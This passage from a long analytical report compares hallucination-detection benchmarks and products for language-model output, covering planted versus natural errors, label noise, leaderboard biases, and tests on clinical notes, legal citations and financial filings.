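| HaluEval | 35,000 items | 30,000 planted; the rest natural | ChatGPT | Kappa 0.811 (natural part only) |
| RAGTruth | 17,790 answers | Natural | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, three Llama 2 models | 91.8% by answer, 78.8% by passage |
| LLM-AggreFact | About 13,000 test claims | Natural | Many; people wrote one of the ten sets | No single figure |
| HaluBench | 15,000 samples | Planted and natural | Several, including those in HaluEval and RAGTruth | – |
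| FaithBench | 750 summaries | Natural | Ten, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – |

Niu and colleagues didn't ask for errors, but they chose the questions and wrote the prompts, so the hallucinations they collected are only partly natural. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) argues for using conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes, and introduces a benchmark made entirely of them. A bank or hospital could build a similar benchmark from its own logs.

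A detector's score also depends on which models wrote the benchmark's answers. In RAGTruth, 14% of GPT-4's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 66% of Mistral 7B's. A detector that catches the obvious errors of a small model from 2023 may do worse on a current model's errors, which are rarer and subtler.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard ranks language models by how often they hallucinate when summarising articles. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, decides which summaries contain a hallucination, so the published rates include HHEM's mistakes. If p is a model's true hallucination rate, c is the detector's catch rate and f is its false alarm rate, the measured rate is:

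cp + f(1 − p)

Suppose a detector catches 70% of hallucinated responses (c) and wrongly flags 5% of the others (f). A model with a true hallucination rate of 3% gets a measured rate of 6.95%, and one with a true rate of 5% gets 8.25%. Both measured rates are too high, and the gap between the models shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.3, but the better model still ranks first.

The order can change if HHEM makes different mistakes on different models. Suppose the second model writes more plainly, so HHEM wrongly flags only 3% of its clean summaries. Its measured hallucination rate falls to 6.35%, and it ranks above the first model even though it hallucinates more. Small gaps on the leaderboard are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between models.

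*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* puts the balanced accuracy of Vectara's detector at 74% to 77%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested a better method, FaithJudge, which prompts language models to judge summaries. It reached 84.0% on FaithBench with OpenAI's o3-mini and 79.5% with GPT-4o. Those are good results on a set chosen to be difficult, but too low to reliably rank two models whose scores differ by one point.

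The leaderboard also treats HHEM's verdicts as correct, so it provides no evidence of HHEM's own accuracy, and a buyer could mistakenly assume that it does. TORTUS's figures have the same weakness. A developer could reach the top of the leaderboard by training a model to avoid only the errors that HHEM catches.

### Planted errors are easier to catch

The gap between planted and natural errors mentioned earlier comes from Chen and colleagues' tests of a Mistral 7B detector on HaluEval and RAGTruth's questions. The team, from Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, fine-tuned Mistral separately on each benchmark's training data. They compared it with five other detectors, which were SelfCheckGPT with two models and Claude Sonnet 3.5 as an LLM judge with three prompts. They also used TRIVIA+, a new set of 3,224 natural answers with much longer sources. The scores below are F1.

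| Detector | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth questions (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini | 87.0% | 34.2% | 61.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 86.9% | 34.6% | 67.5% |
| Claude judge, optimised prompt | 84.3% | 53.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude judge, three examples | 82.8% | 62.8% | 69.2% |
| Claude judge, basic prompt | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |

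The drop in F1 from 99.6% to 67.1% overstates the difference somewhat, because F1 depends on the base rate of hallucinations. Half of the HaluEval items are hallucinations, compared with only about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers, a figure implied by the published precision, catch rate and accuracy. At a base rate of 50%, the same catch and false alarm rates would give an F1 of about 78% on RAGTruth and 75% on TRIVIA+. So roughly a third of the drop on RAGTruth comes from its lower base rate, and the rest from errors that are harder to catch.

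Chen and colleagues also plotted another language model's representations of the answers. HaluEval's planted errors were separate from its correct answers, while natural errors were mixed in with correct ones. One likely reason is that ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong answers, but the right ones came from older datasets. A detector trained on these pairs can learn to recognise ChatGPT's style without checking any facts. That would also explain why Li and colleagues found HaluEval difficult in 2023, when ChatGPT, with no training on the set, judged only 62.6% of the question-answering items correctly.

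Natural errors were even harder to detect in long sources. On TRIVIA+, the fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 72.5% for sources under 1,000 characters to 50.4% for those over 5,000. The F1 of the judge with the basic prompt fell less, from 71.2% to 62.1%. RAGTruth's question-answering sources average about 1,300 characters, while the hypothetical consultation transcript priced earlier had 12,000.

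### Detectors on unfamiliar data

A detector can also do well on a benchmark by recognising the type of task. Dubanowska and colleagues, at Samsung, noticed that in RAGTruth a Llama 2 model hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions but only about half of its answers and summaries. They wrote a "naïve classifier" that flags every business description and passes everything else. Without using the text of the responses, it achieved an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for ReDeEP, the best published detector using the model's internal activity.

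ReDeEP did much worse on each task separately than on all the data together. One version had an AUROC of 0.73 overall, but 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions, which is worse than chance. Distinguishing summaries from business descriptions can raise a detector's overall score, but it doesn't help a hospital that uses the detector only on discharge summaries.

The near-chance results mentioned earlier come from the same study, in which Dubanowska and colleagues took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and ran them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUROC was 0.52 for ReDeEP and between 0.48 and 0.55 for the other four methods. Unlike these detectors, most commercial products read only text, so they could do better.

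*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven detectors that read text, including GPT-5-mini with a prompt and reasoning switched on. Its 6,461 examples come from six human-labelled datasets and cover six tasks, including summarisation, translation and biography. The table shows sentence-level F1 for five of the detectors.

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Summaries by older models | Average over six tasks |
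|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 86.9% | 84.5% | 34.9% | 56.6% | 63.8% |
| LettuceDetect (also trained on RAGTruth) | 84.2% | 71.3% | 36.3% | 84.5% | 63.8% |
| MiniCheck | 46.6% | 73.0% | 37.8% | 87.5% | 63.2% |
| PsiloQA | 9.4% | 9.2% | 38.9% | 90.6% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 61.0% | 56.9% | 49.3% | 88.5% | 69.1% |

The Llama 2 detector beats GPT-5-mini by 26 points on RAGTruth's questions but trails it by 14 on FaithBench. FaithBench is hard for every detector, but that can't explain why the order changed. GPT-5-mini's scores varied least across the six tasks. Without reasoning, its average word-level F1 fell from 49.8% to 42.5%, and a small Qwen model's fell from 44.2% to 29.8%.

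Huang and Lane trace part of the problem to the training data. In PsiloQA's training set, 96% of the examples contain a hallucination, so the detector trained on it flags far too much when errors are rare. This does little harm on the older models' summaries, 91% of which contain an error, but it would make the detector unusable for a hospital with errors in 3% of its notes. The detector trained on RAGTruth summaries has the opposite bias and flags too little.

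On text like its training data, a small fine-tuned model still beat a much newer prompted one by a wide margin. A hospital with thousands of labelled notes could also benefit from fine-tuning, as long as the hospital retested the detector whenever it changed its scribe or note format.

### Detection followed by repair

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tests a system that corrects what it flags, as Abridge's and TORTUS's products do. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on RAGTruth first flags whole answers. The system then splits each flagged answer into claims, and Qwen 2.5 checks every claim against the source. If a claim fails, the system deletes it, rewrites it or replaces it with source text.

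The detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 answers in RAGTruth's test set. According to the human labels, 740 of these contained a hallucination and 176 did not, for a precision of 80.8%. The detector missed another 203 answers that contained hallucinations, so its recall was 78.5% and those answers never reached the repair stage.

The claim checker had a higher catch rate, at 85.8%, but much lower precision. It flagged 2,584 of the claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to the human labels, but only 1,035 of the flagged claims overlapped a marked hallucination, a precision of 40.1%. The strictest flagging standard they tried raised precision only to 46.4% and lowered the catch rate to 78.9%.

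The system edited 83.5% of the clean answers that the detector wrongly flagged (about 147 of 176), or about 8% of all clean answers. With deletion as the only repair, each edited clean answer lost 2.7 claims on average.

Deletion reduced hallucinations most but left only 64% of the text, while rewriting removed fewer hallucinations and kept 80%. The retained text wasn't always useful. In one restaurant description, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the ambience with a sentence from the source about the "scattered and overwhelming" menu, and the study's measure counted the replacement as retained text.

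The size of the improvement depended heavily on which of three LLM judges rated the answers before and after repair. All three ranked deletion as the best repair, but by one judge's ratings it cut the share of bad answers by 39 percentage points, and by another's only 4. The second judge, Google's Gemma 2, rated 98% of the clean answers as hallucinated before any repair. A vendor that measures its corrections with a single LLM judge could therefore get very different results depending on which judge it uses.

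Mulakkayala and colleagues also trained the detector five times with different random starting points and used the best run for the repair test. Four runs had an F1 between 77.5% and 79.6%, but the fifth failed for unknown reasons, with an F1 of 41.4%. A vendor that retrains its detector should therefore test the new version before release, even if it hasn't changed the method.

### Errors in the labels

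Benchmark labels contain mistakes too, and they limit how well a detector can score. RAGTruth's annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers, the rate expected if two annotators each independently mislabeled about 4.3%. A perfect detector scored against one such annotator, on a set where 18% of answers are bad, would get an F1 of only about 89%. The third reviews by Niu and colleagues should have removed some of these mistakes, but not those that both annotators made.

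Annotators make more labeling errors on long documents. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues gave 18 annotators two rounds of training, but individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels per sample and dropped several weak annotators.

In Huang and Lane's benchmark, human annotators marked 10,066 passages as hallucinated, and GPT-5-mini flagged at least part of 7,542 of them (75%). Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the other 2,524 by cause, and it attributed 64% of them to annotator mistakes. If that is right, about 1,600 of the marked passages (16%) aren't hallucinations, and GPT-5-mini's catch rate rises to about 89%.

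This result needs human review. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini both come from OpenAI and may miss the same errors, so GPT-5.4 could be wrongly clearing some of GPT-5-mini's misses. GPT-5.4 also reviewed only the misses, but some of the passages that GPT-5-mini flagged may be mislabeled too, and the annotators may have overlooked other hallucinations. Huang and Lane call the breakdown approximate.

Labelling a benchmark with a language model can inflate detectors' scores. Chen and colleagues relabelled TRIVIA+ with an LLM, which agreed with the human labels 75% of the time. The judge with three examples had an F1 of 92.9% against the LLM's labels, but 69.2% against the human labels. The judge and the labelling model made many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counted as a correct answer. A buyer who sees a score above 90% should ask whether people or a model labelled the test.

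### Head-to-head tests of commercial detectors

Several of the comparisons between detectors come from companies whose own products were among those tested. Patronus AI reported that its detector, Lynx, beat GPT-4o on HaluBench, a benchmark it also built. Cleanlab also compared its own detector with five other methods, as described earlier, but it used public datasets.

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) compared Patronus AI's Lynx, Vectara's HHEM and Cleanlab's TLM with an LLM judge and Prometheus, a model trained to grade answers. Across six retrieval applications, it found that some of the five consistently detected wrong answers with high precision and recall. Each of these products has since changed or is no longer a focus for its original owner, so the early 2025 rankings are a weak guide to buying one now.

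Lynx did less well in an outside project. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used the larger version to screen answers. It caught nearly all hallucinations, but its precision was only 36% to 57% because it also flagged incomplete answers and refusals. The assistant's developers had GPT-5 recheck every flagged answer to remove the false alarms.

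Academics have also tested Jev, a commercial detector from TypeSafe AI that answers yes-or-no questions about a text with a probability. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran it on 44 benchmarks for ten kinds of AI failure. Six covered hallucination, including parts of RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact. Without training on the benchmarks, Jev had a median AUROC of 0.886 across the 31 where they could ask it a standard yes-or-no question.

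Jev's probabilities were off by a median of 17 percentage points, when chance alone would produce about 7. Its average probability didn't match the failure rate in each benchmark, so a threshold of 0.5 flagged too few outputs on some of them. Guo and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with ten labelled examples from the new data. Labelling ten examples is quick, but a hospital with errors in 3% of its notes would have to label several hundred to find ten with errors.

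Guo and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the benchmarks by checking where Jev's high-confidence outputs differed from the labels. They found defects that changed labels in three benchmarks, none of which were hallucination sets. This is mildly reassuring about the small samples of RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact they used, but they did not fully relabel either.

Broader comparisons of commercial products are rare. *OpenHalDet* (2026) covers academic detection methods and refers readers to an older benchmark, HalluMix, for a comparison that includes closed commercial systems.

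### Are the rankings still useful?

Researchers who build benchmarks generally accept that the labels are imperfect but argue that the rankings still hold. Huang and Lane write that differences in annotation style and quality are unlikely to change how detectors rank across their whole benchmark. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) similarly concedes that planted errors may differ from natural ones, which are much more expensive to collect, but argues that correlations between evaluation metrics make planted errors a practical substitute.

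Some rankings are very stable across datasets. In Tang and colleagues' results, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all ten datasets in LLM-AggreFact, even though the datasets differ in subject, annotators and rules. The team's own small classifier, MiniCheck, did better than its predecessor AlignScore on six and about as well on the other four. MiniCheck's average balanced accuracy was 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. These results would have helped a company choose between these detectors in 2024.

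The case for planted errors is weaker. In Chen and colleagues' table, the six detectors rank in nearly opposite orders on HaluEval and TRIVIA+, with a rank correlation of −0.89 (1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones). The judge with the basic prompt comes last on HaluEval and first on TRIVIA+. Six detectors is a small sample, and most of the TRIVIA+ scores are close together, but a buyer who picked the best detector on HaluEval would have chosen the second worst on TRIVIA+. Even the rankings on the two sets of natural errors agree only loosely, with a correlation of 0.31.

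Benchmarks are therefore most useful for ruling out weak detectors, especially when the errors are natural and the vendor hasn't trained on the same dataset. A hospital can't use them to predict how many flags its staff will have to review. At the rates Mulakkayala and colleagues measured on RAGTruth, their detector would catch about 235 of the 300 bad notes in the earlier example of 10,000, but it would also flag about 970 clean ones. Its precision would fall from 81% on the benchmark to about 20% in the hospital, even if it worked as well on clinical notes as on restaurant descriptions.

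## Tests on medical, legal and financial text

Most public benchmarks use news, web pages and business listings. A hospital, law firm or bank would rather see results on text like its own, labeled by people who know the subject. Such tests exist, but specialists' time is expensive, so researchers often use a language model to write the errors and sometimes the labels. The people who built a detector have usually also run the test of it.

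### Hospital summaries checked against the patient's record

VeriFact, a research system built and tested at Stanford, compares a drafted summary of a hospital stay with the patient's earlier notes. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. The draft says doctors intubated him because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes they did it for a procedure. The system marked this claim "not supported". It marked 27 of the summary's 30 claims as supported and one, that he had been vomiting, as not addressed in the record.

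VeriFact splits the summary into claims and the record into facts. It then retrieves up to 50 relevant facts for each claim, and an LLM judge compares the claim with those facts. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) calls the splitting step a core component of checking clinical text, but this step can introduce errors. For example, when a sentence listed several tests and findings, VeriFact extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

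To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from a public collection of intensive care records. Each patient had two summaries, one by the original doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B, the model VeriFact also used for splitting and judging text. Splitting the summaries once into sentences and once into single claims produced 13,290 statements. Three clinicians checked each statement against the patient's record, and the majority decided its label. When all three disagreed, further doctors chose the label. The first round alone took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, or about 16 hours per patient.

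The version published in *NEJM AI* has 13,070 statements, according to Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* reports that VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' labels 93.2% of the time, while the clinicians' best agreement with one another was 88.5%. The preprint had a similar pair of figures, 92.7% and 88.5%, and concluded that VeriFact was better at this than the average clinician. But the 92.7% is for whole sentences and the 88.5% is for single claims. The preprint's figures for the machine-written summaries look different when the units match:

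| Unit checked | VeriFact's agreement with the final label | Clinicians' agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

### Expert disagreement as a ceiling

Even the matched figures measure different things. VeriFact's score compares it with a majority label, which smooths out individual mistakes. The clinicians' score compares one person with another, and a mistake by either one counts as a disagreement. Suppose each clinician independently gives the correct label with probability a, and there are only two labels. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for single claims:

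a² + (1 − a)² = 0.885, which gives a ≈ 0.94

One clinician would therefore match the correct label on about 94% of claims, compared with VeriFact's 88.8%. The same calculation for sentences gives about 92%, roughly level with VeriFact. These estimates are rough because an ambiguous record can mislead several clinicians at once, so their mistakes probably aren't independent.

As with RAGTruth, disagreement among the labellers limits how high a detector can score. If each clinician were right 94% of the time, a majority of three would be wrong only about 1% of the time, so the limit across all statements would be high.

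Agreement among clinicians is much lower for possible errors. Among statements in the machine-written summaries that at least one clinician marked "not supported", the clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. Three reviewers who split two to one have an agreement of 33%, so they must rarely have been unanimous that a statement was unsupported. Selecting statements this way exaggerates the disagreement, since it leaves out everything that all three approved. But a catch rate depends on these statements, and a single vote often decided whether one of them counted as an error.

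Most statements in the machine-written summaries were supported, so a program that approved every statement would also have had high agreement. VeriFact did worse on the doctors' own summaries, which include facts from bedside conversations and from wards whose notes aren't in the collection. Its agreement was about 79%, even after Chung and colleagues merged "not supported" and "not addressed" into one label. They expect its performance to fall similarly if a clinician adds new information to a machine-written draft.

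### Errors that could change a patient's treatment

A hospital also needs to know how serious the missed errors are. Asgari and colleagues published a clinical safety framework in *npj Digital Medicine* for grading each error in a drafted note. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript of the consultation, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or treatment. The study, by TORTUS staff, tested ways of writing notes, not a detector.

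Of the 191 sentences with a hallucination, 84 (44%) had a major one. The doctors also found 1,712 sentences in the transcripts that the notes should have covered but didn't, and 286 of these omissions were major. A detector that caught every hallucination but ignored omissions would miss 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%.

TORTUS used the framework to choose between prompts. One change reduced major hallucinations from four to one in a set of 25 notes, which could easily be chance. In another experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, and it produced 25 major hallucinations. That increase is too large to be chance, and it is evidence against the intuitive idea that a model makes fewer mistakes when it works from a list of facts.

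Labelled notes like these would make a good but small test for a detector, because the errors are natural and doctors have graded them. A detector that caught all 84 major hallucinations could still have a true miss rate of up to 3.6% by the rule of three. The rate could be higher if the errors cluster, which they probably do because all 450 notes come from the same 25 mock consultations.

### Whether a cited case exists

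In 2024, Stanford researchers tested legal research products that vendors had promoted as a way to avoid invented citations. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% of queries accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal products tested. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries, often because it refused to answer or didn't support its claims. These products have changed since, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

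More recent work concentrates on checking citations after someone has written them. Lookups and citators can do only part of this. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) writes that someone must still read a real case carefully to tell whether it supports the point, and that spotting a harmful argument takes a lawyer who knows the client and the matter. Hicks also cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that relied on decisions courts had set aside.

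Vendors say their commercial checkers catch several kinds of mistake. BriefCatch's RealityCheck combines a database search with AI analysis to find invented citations, misquotations and inaccurate holdings, according to the ABA Journal. Georgia Tech students built a free checker, with funding from IBM, that tests whether a cited case exists and whether it supports the text. They ran it on 26 court filings with false citations, which took about eight minutes per document. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), calls the tool accurate but gives no catch rate or false alarm rate. The students also released a test dataset that others can use to measure both rates.

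*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a study from Princeton, reports error rates for a similar design. The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case held, checked them against Westlaw, and found that only 42 were correct. They then gave several models a tool for searching CourtListener and the web and told them to find the errors.

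| System | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search caught more errors than any other system, but about three in five of its flags were wrong. Precision would be lower in practice for both GPT-5 and Claude Code, because about a quarter of the citations in the dataset are bad, a higher share than in real drafts. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft legal documents, 6.57% of its citations were invented or had the wrong case name. At that rate, and with the same mix of errors, roughly 13% of GPT-5's flags and 41% of Claude Code's would be right.

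Some of the false alarms come from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test included 132 genuine citations that couldn't be found there. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinations, while GPT-5 searched other sources more often and flagged 25%. A checker with access to Westlaw or LexisNexis should do better on these, but people who represent themselves in court can rarely afford one.

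Catch rates also varied by type of error. All but the smallest model found more than 80% of invented cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. Long documents would be even harder to check. GPT-5 ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, which have a median of two citations each, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

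### Whether the case supports the point

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested this question separately by giving each model the full opinion. Their dataset, PARCEL, has 3,396 short descriptions of 85 recent decisions by New York's highest court, of the kind lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. A language model wrote accurate descriptions and then altered them. Some alterations contradict the opinion, for example by changing "affirmed" to "reversed", and others add a detail that isn't in it.

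The best of seven models, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 97% of the descriptions correctly. It may have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz had used it to collect the real examples behind the dataset and apparently to write the descriptions. On average, the seven models approved 4.3% of the contradictions but 15.4% of the unsupported additions. The weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, approved nearly half of the additions. The models were also relatively poor at noticing when a description attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or the reverse. Presenting a dissent as the majority's view is a serious mistake in a brief, because a dissent isn't binding.

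Each description's label follows from the instruction the model received when it wrote the text. No lawyer labelled the descriptions, and some labels are debatable. One description says that an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". It is labelled "not found" because the opinion gives only the section number of the traffic law, but that section covers this offence. Most models approved the description, as most lawyers probably would. The case resembles Abridge's "diabetes" example, and a strict checker would raise a false alarm.

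Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since all seven were wrong on only eight descriptions. But a simple majority vote among the seven would do worse than Gemini 3 Flash alone, because at least four models were wrong on 158 descriptions (4.7%). A vote among the best few models might do better.

### Figures and units in company filings

Numbers are hard to check because their units and dates are often elsewhere on the page. Suppose a table headed "in millions of dollars" gives revenue of 4,182 in the column for 2024. An answer of "$4.2 billion" is correct, although it matches no figure in the table. "$4,182" matches the table's digits but is wrong by a factor of a million, and "$4,182 million in 2023" has the right amount but the wrong year. Problems with scale probably help explain the 46.6% miss rate reported earlier for the size of financial figures.

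Derived figures are also hard to check. If revenue is $500 million and the cost of sales is $188 million, the gross margin is 62.4%, but the filing may not state it. A classifier that searches for supporting text will then find none, even when given the right table. Akinfaderin and Subramanian found that language models also get such calculations wrong when given the right filings.

FinGround (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), from the University of Hong Kong and the company Stellaris AI, sorts claims into six types. To check a calculated figure, it picks one of 47 formulas, takes the inputs from the table and recalculates the figure. It accepts the stated figure if it is within 0.5% of the recalculated one. This tolerance allows for rounding, but it would also let through a $50 million error in a calculated profit of $10 billion.

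The developers tested FinGround on 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which three finance experts had labelled claim by claim (kappa 0.83). It caught 90.2% of the hallucinated claims with a precision of 92.7%, compared with 73.8% and 78.9% for Vectara's HHEM. It is unclear whether these results use the experts' labels or GPT-4o's, because the paper elsewhere describes FinGround's F1 of 91.4% as a score against GPT-4o's labels. On 200 answers that experts labelled without seeing GPT-4o's labels, FinGround's F1 was 90.8%, so the choice of labels seems to matter little.

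FinGround's catch rate fell to 71.4% for wrong figures within 5% of the correct value, such as 64.2% instead of 62.4%. About half of its false alarms involved words such as "approximately", and another 31% involved figures that a company had later restated, so that two filings gave different numbers for the same year.

Guo, Wu and Yiu also had 24 analysts at a financial firm use the system for four weeks. In 1,847 queries, the analysts reported 27 errors that the system had missed, more than half of them in calculations whose inputs the search step had failed to retrieve. The analysts could report only the errors they noticed, so the true number may be higher.

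PHANTOM, a larger public dataset, covers long filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question, and human experts checked a subset. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) compared 15,443 of these pairs and found that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the correct ones 35.0. By their figures, a program that ignored the filings and flagged every answer longer than 55 words would catch about three quarters of the hallucinations and wrongly flag about a quarter of the correct answers. A high score on PHANTOM is therefore weak evidence that a detector can check facts.

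Chen, Zhu and Wang then had a language model write nine types of financial error based on PHANTOM. The LLM judge they tested missed 5.3% of the easiest type and 46.8% of the hardest. A new prompt raised its overall accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%, but the prompt included the correct answer, which a bank checking a chatbot wouldn't have.

Chen, Zhu and Wang also found that the judge caught small edits more reliably than large rewrites. They measured how far the whole answer departed from the correct one, while the FinGround test measured how close a wrong figure was to the right one. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with FinGround's trouble with near misses. A single changed word may stand out in a sentence that otherwise follows the filing, while a slightly wrong percentage can look like rounding.

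### How sector text compares with general text

These results don't show that sector text is always harder than general text. HHEM's precision and catch rate on financial answers are in the same range as its balanced accuracy on general summaries, although the measures aren't directly comparable. The 97% on PARCEL is far above any result on FaithBench. Scores tend to be highest on planted errors, as they do on general benchmarks, and most of the legal and financial errors in these tests were planted.

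Access to the right source seems to matter more than the subject. Models did well on PARCEL when given the whole opinion. When they had to find it themselves, search raised GPT-5's catch rate by 26 percentage points but still left many citations unchecked. VeriFact's agreement with clinicians was still rising at 50 retrieved facts, the most its hardware could handle. A hospital or law firm that buys a detector should test the search step on its own records, because even a good classifier can't make up for a source the search failed to find.

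Training data from the sector also helps. Guo, Wu and Yiu calibrated HHEM on 500 financial examples and fine-tuned SelfCheckGPT on 1,000, which raised their F1 scores by 5 to 7 points. Both still scored at least 10 points below FinGround, mostly because they were worse at recalculating figures and reading tables.

| Test | Material | Errors | Who set the labels | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
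| Chung and colleagues | 100 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital, 2001–2012 | Natural | At least three clinicians per statement | VeriFact's developers |
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes on 25 mock consultations | Natural | Two doctors per sentence | Staff of the scribe's vendor |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,300 short legal excerpts | Mostly planted | The researchers | Developers of the search system |
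| Demir and Canbaz | 85 decisions of one court | Planted | Instructions to a language model | Academics testing other firms' models |
| Guo, Wu and Yiu | 1,200 answers about company finances | Natural | Three finance experts | FinGround's developers |
| Chen, Zhu and Wang | 4,086 answers about SEC filings | Planted | A language model | Developers of the improved prompt |

The thousands of statements in these datasets come from far fewer patients, consultations and court decisions. The Boston records predate AI scribes and leave out most of the hospital's other wards. PARCEL excludes decisions that triggered a language model's safety filter, such as those with detailed accounts of homicide or sexual violence, so it is a poor guide for criminal lawyers. HHEM is the only commercial hallucination detector tested in the table, and the developers of a competing system ran that test to compare it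 with their own.

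## Errors found after deployment in clinics and courts

The tests described so far mostly took place before anyone relied on the output. Once a product is in use, its errors end up in medical records and court filings, where auditors, opposing lawyers and judges sometimes find them. An auditor who checks every note in a fixed set can calculate an error rate. A false citation in a brief is discovered only if somebody looks it up, so court cases can show how a check fails but don't provide an error rate.

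### Three scribes and 142 consultations

The halved paracetamol dose and the 31.3% error rate mentioned earlier come from the audit by Fox and colleagues. They tested scribes that clinics already use, but no real patients took part. The team used 57 recorded UK consultations between clinicians and actors, 45 simulated US outpatient visits and 40 scenarios it wrote. It ran these through the three products, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes.

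The error rate varied a lot with the material. At least one verified error appeared in 43.4% of notes on the UK recordings, 28.3% on the US visits and 17.2% on the team's own scenarios, even though 30 of those scenarios contained details that scribes tend to get wrong. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of consultations. It could be higher in real consultations, which are longer and messier. But none of the scribes had access to a patient record, which might have prevented them from inventing names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors, the overall rate falls to 24.8%.

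Fox and colleagues counted hallucinations, omissions and misplaced text as errors. An AI model checked each note 12 times and flagged 13,678 possible errors, then set aside 7,780 as unimportant. Two models from different companies tried to refute each of the rest, and a third decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings, of which 143 were omissions.

Of the 617 surviving errors with a severity grade, 476 (77%) were critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety. The models had already removed most of the minor errors, so the 77% doesn't apply to all scribe errors.

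In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies is inaudible, and the note records an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another note, the scribe replaces the ibuprofen a patient takes for cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody mentioned. A groundedness check should catch both errors because nothing in the transcript supports them.

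Two of the products also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient but can't, yet the note has an examination section describing the rash. This error is harder to detect because, if the patient described the rash, a classifier may find support for the description and pass it unless it also checks who observed the rash and how.

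The audit can't show how well any detection layer works, because Fox and colleagues don't name the products or report whether the products have one. If a scribe has a layer, its error rate counts only the errors left after screening; otherwise it is a base rate. The three products had rates of 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, and the one with the lowest rate could have an excellent detector or just a better model for writing notes. Fox and colleagues also warn against ranking the products, partly because one received transcripts and the other two received audio.

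In a companion study, the team tested whether LLM judges could catch such errors. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at separating clean notes from notes with added or altered content, where 0.5 is random guessing, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. A redesigned prompt made the judge list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. With that prompt, the judge caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. An ordinary LLM judge would probably miss most omissions in a scribe company's notes.

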